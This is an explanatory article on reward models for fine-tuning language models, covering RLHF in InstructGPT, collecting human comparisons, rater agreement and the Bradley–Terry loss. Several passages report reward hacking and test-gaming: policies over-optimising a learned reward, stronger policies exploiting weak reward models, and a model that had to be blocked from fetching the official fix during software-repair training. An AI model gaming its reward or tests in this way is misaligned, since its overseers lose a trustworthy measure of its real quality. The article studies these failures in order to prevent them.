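# Reward models for fine-tuning language models: learning from preferences, scoring reasoning steps and using AI-generated labels

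## What a reward model is and where it sits in training

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number that stands in for a person's judgement of the answer. Developers of chat assistants use these numbers to train a language model to give higher-scoring answers. When the underlying judgements come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

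The procedure exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a reward function for this task using the robot's sensor readings, and a rough substitute often leads to behaviour that satisfies the function but isn't what its designer wanted.

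Text has the same difficulty. Researchers have long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, noted that ROUGE scores correlate poorly with human judgement. Training a model to imitate human examples does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it trains the model to copy the bad examples in the data as well as the good ones.

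### One prompt through the three stages of InstructGPT

A language model predicts text one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token based on the tokens before it. A token is a word or piece of a word. Given text from a user, called the prompt, the model can produce many different responses, some more likely than others. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training a policy shifts probability from some responses to others.

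*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. One of its sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". GPT-3 had learned only to continue text from the internet, so it might well have followed this prompt with more items for a to-do list.

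The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A hired labeller writes a good answer to the career prompt, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts. The resulting policy answers questions instead of continuing them, but its training has not included any information about which of its own answers are better.

The second stage supplies that information. The fine-tuned policy writes several responses to the career prompt, and a labeller ranks them. If one response gives five concrete suggestions and another gives seven vague ones, the labeller will probably rank the concrete one higher. OpenAI gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to them. This model began as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. The researchers removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into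 next-token predictions, and had the network output a single number, the response's score, instead. Training then pushed the preferred response's score above the other's. Because only the difference between two scores is meaningful, the researchers could shift the scale to make the labellers' own written answers average zero.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with about 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses.

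Without a constraint, this loop tends to go wrong because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, most of them from supervised policies, and its scores are less trustworthy on text that looks very different. A policy that moves far enough from those responses can find ones that score well but read badly. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. OpenAI addressed it with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues, who had used the same penalty on summaries, said it also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

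The results made the method famous. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Supervised fine-tuning produced part of the gain, and the reward model added more. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from the supplied text (21% of cases against 41%). Reinforcement learning lowered performance on several public benchmarks, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into training. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not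 to any broader notion of human values.

A reward model is useful even without the third stage. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to the career prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires generating N times as much text for every answer. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on responses selected this way, a method called rejection sampling. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, several influential early projects used rejection sampling as a baseline, including Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Anthropic's first assistant.

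### From simulated robots to chat assistants

The idea of fitting a reward to comparisons predates language models that could hold a conversation. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. One network learned to predict the choices, and a second learned to act in ways the first scored highly. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight robotics tasks. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no true reward to compare with, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

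Asking a person to score every attempt would have been far too expensive. With a learned reward, people judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward network extrapolated to the rest. All later reward models save labor in the same way and carry the same risk that the network extrapolates wrongly. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the goal. On the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on indefinitely. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

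Stiennon and colleagues next ran the same loop on language models, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Some of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for these models by about five percentage points, but people still chose the 6.7-billion-parameter version over the reference about 65% of the time.

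The move from robots to text simplified the reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Training Overview* lists the differences. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a response to a prompt usually ends the episode. The policy receives one reward for the complete response instead of a reward at every step. It also starts as a capable language model instead of from random behaviour, so its existing abilities are worth protecting with a KL penalty. By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, InstructGPT's three stages were the accepted way to train a chat assistant.

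### Human comparisons, AI judgements and verifiable rewards

Human comparisons were the original source of reward, and they apply to the widest range of tasks. A person can prefer one response for its tone, tact or usefulness without being able to define any of these. But people are slow and expensive, and they can only reward what they can see. In the Atari experiments, the system trained on real human feedback never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge. A long legal memo or a large computer program poses the same problem on a bigger scale.

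With AI judgements, a language model, usually called a judge model, compares or grades responses in place of a person. The developer may give it a rubric (a list of criteria for the response) or a more general statement of principles. Judge models can assess nearly the same range of open-ended tasks as people and can work through far more material. They are useful for marking mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to look up. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) used a judge model to select training problems of medium difficulty. The model attempted each problem four times, the judge marked the proofs, and the researchers kept the 9,597 problems with one to three successes. However, the judge's mistakes become part of the training signal. If the judge accepts a certain kind of faulty proof, training rewards the policy for producing more of them.

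A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as whether an answer matches the known one, a program passes its tests, or a computer accepts a formal proof. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a set of programming problems, used for NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super, in which a solution gets a reward of 1 if it earns full credit and 0 otherwise. Because no network has to estimate quality, the reward doesn't become less reliable when the policy starts writing unfamiliar text. But these checks can't measure every quality that matters. For the career prompt, a program could confirm that the response contains exactly five ideas, but not that any of them would help.

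Checks also have their own problems. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training an earlier NVIDIA model on software repairs, where hidden tests decide the reward. NVIDIA found that the final test result could sometimes reward or penalise an attempt wrongly. The engineers also had to stop the model from looking up the official fix, so they deleted all later versions of the code from the test environment and blocked the commands that could fetch them from the internet.

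In practice, the three sources overlap. A correct mathematical answer can be written in different ways, so NVIDIA used a judge model to decide whether answers in mathematics and science matched the reference. That reward counts as verifiable even though it depends on a language model's judgment. Judge models are also often trained on human comparisons.

### Reward models in late 2026

Reinforcement learning was once a small last step after pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. It has since come to use more computing than pretraining. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing is divided. Between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, the share used for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rose from 5% to 55%, while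 pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for later quarters are estimates.

Individual models show the same shift. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, used about 5% as many processor hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Beam, an open model from October 2026, used more than 1.7 times as many for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and Inkling 2 Small, from November, used roughly 4 times as many, though the last figure depends on a guess about how many processors the developer used. Processor hours also overstate the shift somewhat, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses the hardware less fully.

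Beam's training involved over 100 million rollouts, or sampled attempts at a task. Contractors in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At that speed, one person working nonstop would need nine to sixteen years to make 100 million judgements, and reading responses takes longer than watching clips. Nearly all reward at this scale therefore has to be computed automatically.

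Much of the growth has been in verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, applied them to only about 10,000 prompts after a much larger round of preference training. DeepSeek R1 relied mainly on them, then brought in preference reward models in a final mixed stage to refine the result. By November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) described training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage. Its experiments dropped the KL penalty, and one run on software tasks still raised the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. The InstructGPT recipe therefore no longer describes all reinforcement learning on language models, though its vocabulary still applies.

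Reward models are still used where outputs can't be checked automatically, but their place in training changed within a year in NVIDIA's 2026 models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) puts verifiable rewards first and uses RLHF in a separate later stage to improve instruction-following and general interaction quality. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes one joint stage that sends each sample to whichever verifier or reward model suits it. NVIDIA then trained several specialist copies of the model. It trained the one for chat quality mainly by RLHF, on a mixture that included newly collected preference data. A later stage merged the specialists into the main model. The main model wrote responses, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Lambert reports similar merging in DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. In such a pipeline, a reward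 model may never score the final model during the merge, and influences it through a specialist instead.

InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly to save compute and partly because training a larger one could be unstable. That mismatch looks riskier now, as *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that stronger policies increasingly exploit flaws in the reward model, particularly a smaller or weaker one. Generative reward models, which are judge models that write out their reasoning before giving a score, reduce this problem, but substantial failures remain. NVIDIA therefore trained a larger generative reward model on more data and built it on the same large model as the policy.

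For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models that output only a number. Instead, the policy acts as its own generative reward model and grades responses against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers, and the grader still learns from a small, varied set of human annotations. DeepSeek says the design produces robust scores, but its description includes no direct comparison with a conventional reward model. Lambert finds in *Reward Modeling* that generative reward models still tend to trail conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks, though the work cited there on generative models dates from 2024 and 2025.

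## Collecting human comparisons

Anyone collecting human judgements to train a reward model has to decide which prompts to use, which models will answer them, who will rate the answers and how the raters will record their preferences.

### Prompts and responses

About 26,600 of InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts for comparisons came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Raters wrote the rest, and theirs came first because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, capped the number of prompts from any one user at 200 and deleted personal information. They also put all of each customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so the test would measure performance on new customers.

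A reward model learns little about requests that are missing from this collection. InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise in a question, and the researchers suspected that too few of their prompts contained one. Over 96% of their prompts were in English. To cover a wider range of requests, NVIDIA researchers sampled real chatbot conversations by topic, difficulty and language for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. It covers 13 natural languages and 14 programming languages.

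The responses to each prompt also have to differ in ways that people care about. NVIDIA used 17 models and always paired responses from two different ones. But using many models doesn't guarantee variety, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses expressing different values, then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country, while the models' English responses nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Raters who would have preferred a response with a religious outlook can't show that preference if none of the responses has one.

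To fix this, they asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of four-response sets containing at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on these sets learned a range of preferences better than models trained on responses sampled separately from all 21 models.

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking nine responses involves much less reading than comparing 36 separate pairs. But pairs from the same prompt share responses, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs and treated them as independent examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They instead put all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step. Anthropic and NVIDIA showed raters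 only two responses at a time.

### Scales and ties

A rater can just pick the better response or also record how much better it is. OpenAI's raters scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice) and then ranked the responses from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark similar responses as ties but dropped tied pairs before training.

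Anthropic let raters indicate how strongly they preferred a response, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. NVIDIA offered six levels, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better". Raters could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses. Averaging several raters' answers still produced some ties, which NVIDIA left out of training. All three developers therefore trained only on pairs with a winner.

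Slight preferences may be unreliable even when raters are free to call two responses "about the same". For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who had that option repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Where they had first called one response only slightly better, they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases, which is not far from a coin toss, though the sample is tiny.

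The strength of a preference can still be useful if the developer measures it well. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a reward model trained to account for how strongly raters preferred each response. Measuring strength by agreement among four raters raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on RewardBench, a test for reward models. The time a rater took to decide was not a useful measure.

### Instructions and checks on raters

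OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, though they made the final selection subjectively.

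The instructions defined helpful, truthful and harmless responses and said how to trade one quality against another. Raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those used to judge the finished system.

Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom, mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The raters held open-ended conversations with the models and chose the better of two responses at each turn. The researchers selected raters by the quality of their writing instead of checking their labels, and later found that they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. Raters also often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

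An instruction meant to expose weaknesses caused a more serious problem. Anthropic asked raters to provoke bad behaviour and choose the *more* harmful response, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Some policies trained on this data recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised others to have raters choose the better response instead.

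NVIDIA required raters to have a relevant degree for science prompts, work experience for programming prompts and fluency for prompts in other languages. Three to five people judged each pair and justified their choices in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models. NVIDIA kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and discarded the pair if even those differed widely. The remaining labels had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Because the filter had already removed much of the disagreement, that figure is a poor measure of how often the raters agreed at first.

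### Why agreement between raters limits accuracy

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of raters it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of new raters with 69.6%.

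These accuracies are better than they look, because disagreement between raters limits what a model can achieve. Suppose a randomly chosen rater prefers response A to response B with probability p. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Without information about who is judging, a model does best by always predicting the more popular response, which matches a single rater with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

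If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting a rater's choice depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair were equally contested, the limit would be about 84%. If raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, it would be about 72.6%. Real data lie somewhere between the two. InstructGPT's reward model predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater did, so it may have had little room to improve. Finding out how much would have required several judgements of each pair, but OpenAI collected only one for most pairs.

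A developer can estimate the limit directly by having several raters judge each pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters for each pair, and a typical rater agrees with the majority 74.1% of the time. A model can beat that figure by predicting the majority more consistently than one person does, but according to the dataset's documentation, accuracy above 78% probably indicates leaked test data or faulty labels.

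Better-defined tasks can raise agreement. Raters for *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. Reward models tolerated some random labeling error when *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs.

Disagreement is harder to handle when raters really hold different opinions. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models score two responses about as far apart when raters disagree as when they agree, even after training on every rater's label. Fine-tuning then rewards the policy for taking one side of a divisive question as strongly as if raters had agreed.

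### Why comparisons go stale

Comparisons become less useful as training moves the policy away from the kinds of responses the raters saw. The problem is worst for high-scoring responses, which are rare in the original data but common in the new policy's output.

Anthropic dealt with this by refreshing its data and models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Raters talked to the best current policies and compared their responses. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, and used it to train a new policy for the raters to talk to. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, so the researchers gave raters several versions of the policy at once to preserve some variety.

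The final reward model predicted raters' choices with 74% accuracy on responses from the initial model, 70% on best-of-N responses chosen by an earlier reward model, and 67% on responses from the weekly policies. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so new comparisons contain distinctions that the old ones lack.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from having more data by training two policies with identical settings, each using about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's comparisons all came from the initial model, while the second's were split evenly between the initial model, the best-of-N responses and the weekly policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for fresher data, though it doesn't separate the effect of the weekly refresh from that of the best-of-N responses.

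*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes three ways to use data from successive rounds of such a loop: keep only the latest round, pool all rounds or sample from each. In the experiments of *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), when each comparison paired a response from the current policy with one from the original policy, the current policy won almost every time and soon stopped improving. Pairing two responses from the current policy kept the comparisons informative. When new labels are too expensive, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a way to use existing labels to correct the reward model for the policy's drift.

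### Whether a label records a preference

All of this assumes that a rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often false, particularly for questions about values. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real opinion.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems salient.
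- A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or careless reading.
- A genuine preference stays reasonably stable when the question is repeated or reworded.

Their evidence comes from two datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, one rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and only one as a genuine preference. In PluriHarms, people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

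Inconsistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that these errors don't cancel out and that a standard model of random noise wouldn't capture them.

The evidence is weaker for pairwise comparisons than for ratings, because both datasets use numerical scores, which can drift even when a person's ordering of two responses stays the same. However, the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that pairwise choices can be unstable too. The 44 PRISM cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so their breakdown doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. A rater who gives nearly every prompt a high harm score will also look consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency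 and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

They propose four tests: repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, and check whether a rater takes similar positions on related items. Repeating only a small set of items would keep the cost down. None of these tests would detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", so they also recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups.

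In PluriHarms, raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency. A developer therefore can't screen out inconsistent raters with a background questionnaire and should instead measure consistency during the work itself.

### Three roles for raters

Developers need a reason to follow raters' preferences, even when those preferences are perfectly stable. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or a community's views. Or they may have authority to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Each role calls for different raters and different checks.

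| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with designers' labels and with each other | As noise; a majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Agreement with each other | A majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Not by agreement | Keep the proportions on each side |
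| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | As a question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers. He classifies Anthropic's project as evidence because its raters applied their own understanding of the terms. Neither project fits its category perfectly. OpenAI also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which makes more sense if raters supply knowledge the researchers lack. Coyne suspects that vague instructions account for some of the low agreement between raters, since one person may be guessing what the company wants while another gives a personal opinion.

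The meaning of an agreement figure therefore depends on what the raters were hired to do. If OpenAI wanted them to extend its researchers' judgement, 73% agreement shows a good deal of error. If it wanted to learn what the public thinks, the disagreement is useful information, but the raters were a poor sample of the public. They were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35.

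Coyne recommends collecting judgements of different qualities separately. A company might use raters who share its taste to judge tone, people with medical knowledge to judge advice on dosage, and a representative sample to judge offensiveness. For politically controversial questions, Coyne favours giving a randomly chosen panel real authority over the outcome. NVIDIA's practice of discarding pairs with wide disagreement would suit the medical questions but would remove much of the information the developer needs about offensiveness. Coyne's argument is conceptual, without experiments, and he does not explain how to weigh the separate judgements when they conflict.

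## Fitting a scalar score to pairwise comparisons

Raters choose between two responses, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response on its own. Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength s and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

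s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers write each strength as e^r, where r is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the score gap is 0, each response gets 50% of choices. The higher-scoring response gets 73% when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring response is chosen.

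### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training uses maximum likelihood: it looks for the network parameters that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which parameters are best, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes a loss of

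−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Some software computes log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) instead, which is the same quantity. Lambert points out that the logarithm has to be taken before averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. It would also penalise confident mistakes less, since the penalty for each is at most 1 in probability but has no upper limit in log-probability.

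Suppose the reward model gives the concrete answer to the career prompt a score of 1.2 and the vague one 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that the rater prefers the concrete answer. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chose the concrete answer, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater chose the vague one.

Writing Δ for r_chosen − r_rejected, the derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the chosen score and +(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the rejected one. A training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to the weight 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the model had given to the outcome opposite to the label. In the example, the weight is 0.31 with the original label and 0.69 with the reversed one. The weight is about 0.5 when the two scores are similar and approaches 1 when the model scores the rejected response far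 above the chosen one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) instead places the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores, which contradicts the formula. Some pairs with weights near 1 are the model's worst mistakes and others are labelling errors, and the loss treats them the same way.

When raters disagree, the best-fitting score gap is finite. If 73% of raters prefer A, their labels widen the gap with a force of 0.73 × (1 − σ), where σ is the model's predicted probability that A is preferred, and the other labels narrow it with a force of 0.27 × σ. These forces are equal when σ is 0.73, so the best-fitting gap is ln(0.73/0.27), about 0.99. If everyone prefers A, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Most pairs in a dataset like InstructGPT's have a single label and so look unanimous. Their gaps stay moderate only because the network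 has to fit many similar pairs at once, some of which have opposite labels.

### Why only differences within a prompt carry meaning

Adding 5 to the score of every response to the career prompt doesn't change the gaps between those scores, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. The shift can also differ between prompts, because raters never compare responses to different prompts. A medical answer with a score of 2.1 therefore isn't necessarily better than a poem with a score of 1.4. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that developers should either fix the scale by convention or read the scores only as comparisons.

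Developers do compare raw scores across prompts, though. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each prompt, the system keeps the highest-scoring response as training data only if its score passes a fixed threshold. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee that this threshold represents the same quality for every prompt. The threshold works to the extent that the network, which uses the same parameters for all prompts, happens to score them on a similar scale.

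There is some evidence that scores learned from pairwise comparisons also track absolute quality. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked people to rate responses from 1 to 7 and found that average reward-model scores rose with the ratings, for both helpfulness and safety. But where it needed an absolute cut-off, Meta added a second term to the pairwise loss that trained the safety model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. At a fixed threshold, the share of unsafe responses the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

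### Architecture, starting model and number of epochs

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token of a text. The list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A standard reward model takes the final hidden state at the last token of the response, usually a special end-of-text token, and passes it through a linear head, which multiplies each entry by a learned weight and sums the results to get the score. The head uses the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so the hidden states at earlier tokens contain no information about the rest of the response.

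If the language model were frozen, fitting the head would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' hidden states, as Liu and colleagues note. In practice, developers train the whole network. Each response in a pair normally goes through it separately, so the finished model can score a response on its own. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training shortcut that puts the prompt and all its responses into one sequence, with the responses in random order. Meta found this more efficient and no less accurate.

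Developers disagree about which version of the language model to start from. Meta started Llama 2's reward models from chat-model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. It argued that a reward model without that knowledge might favour invented facts because it couldn't recognise them. For Llama 3, Meta started from the pretrained model instead. OpenAI got similar results for InstructGPT whether it started from plain GPT-3 or from a fine-tuned version. None of this suggests that the stage of training matters much, though the choice of base model affects the values the reward model picks up and the results of training against it. Size has a clearer effect. In Meta's tests, larger reward models were generally more accurate, as were those trained on more data. Accuracy was still rising when Meta ran out of comparisons.

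Reward models are usually trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data. OpenAI and Meta both found that further passes led to overfitting. InstructGPT's reward model was much more sensitive to the number of epochs than to the learning rate (the size of each training step), which OpenAI could change by up to 50% with little effect. Overfitting happens partly because the model can always lower the loss on a correctly ranked pair by widening the gap between the two scores, and on a second pass it can do so by memorising the pair.

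### Variants of the loss

A prompt's pairs share responses, so OpenAI put them all into one training step to prevent overfitting. It also divided the loss by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine ranked responses (36 pairs) wouldn't count six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs). Grouping the pairs also saves computation, since the network processes each of the nine responses once instead of once for each of the eight pairs it appears in.

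**Rankings as a whole.** The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response with score r is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the responses that remain. For scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.57 × 0.60, or 0.34, giving a loss of 1.07. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert cites the Starling models as early examples of training with this loss. Under Plackett–Luce, the chance that one response outranks another is still σ of their score gap, so this loss and the grouped one estimate the same scores. Plackett–Luce has the advantage of counting a ranking as one observation instead of 36 overlapping ones, but it needs complete rankings without ties.

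**Margins.** Llama 2's raters recorded how much better the chosen response was on a four-point scale. Meta used these ratings to set a margin m in the loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), with a larger m for stronger preferences. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

Adding a margin raised average accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with margins of up to 1 and 62.9% with margins of up to 3. The larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but lowered it slightly on the closest pairs. They also split the scores into a high cluster and a low one, which Meta flagged as a possible problem for reinforcement learning. With a margin, a score gap no longer converts directly into a preference probability. Meta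 dropped the term for Llama 3 because it made less difference as the data grew. A margin is therefore most worth trying when data are scarce and raters grade the strength of their preferences reliably.

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties, so developers usually discard tied pairs, which wastes more data as policies improve. Over Meta's 14 batches of comparisons, the share that raters marked "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply because the newer models' responses were harder to tell apart.

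The model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 allows for ties. A wins with probability σ(Δ − c) and B wins with probability σ(−Δ − c), where Δ is A's score minus B's and c is a threshold. The remaining probability goes to a tie. With a threshold of 0.5, two responses with equal scores tie 24% of the time, and two responses 3 points apart tie 5% of the time. Training on a tie therefore draws the two scores together. Davidson's 1970 alternative makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that Davidson's model can be split into the probability that the rater declares a tie and the probability that each response wins if there is no tie. The second part is exactly Bradley–Terry, which isn't true of the Rao–Kupper model.

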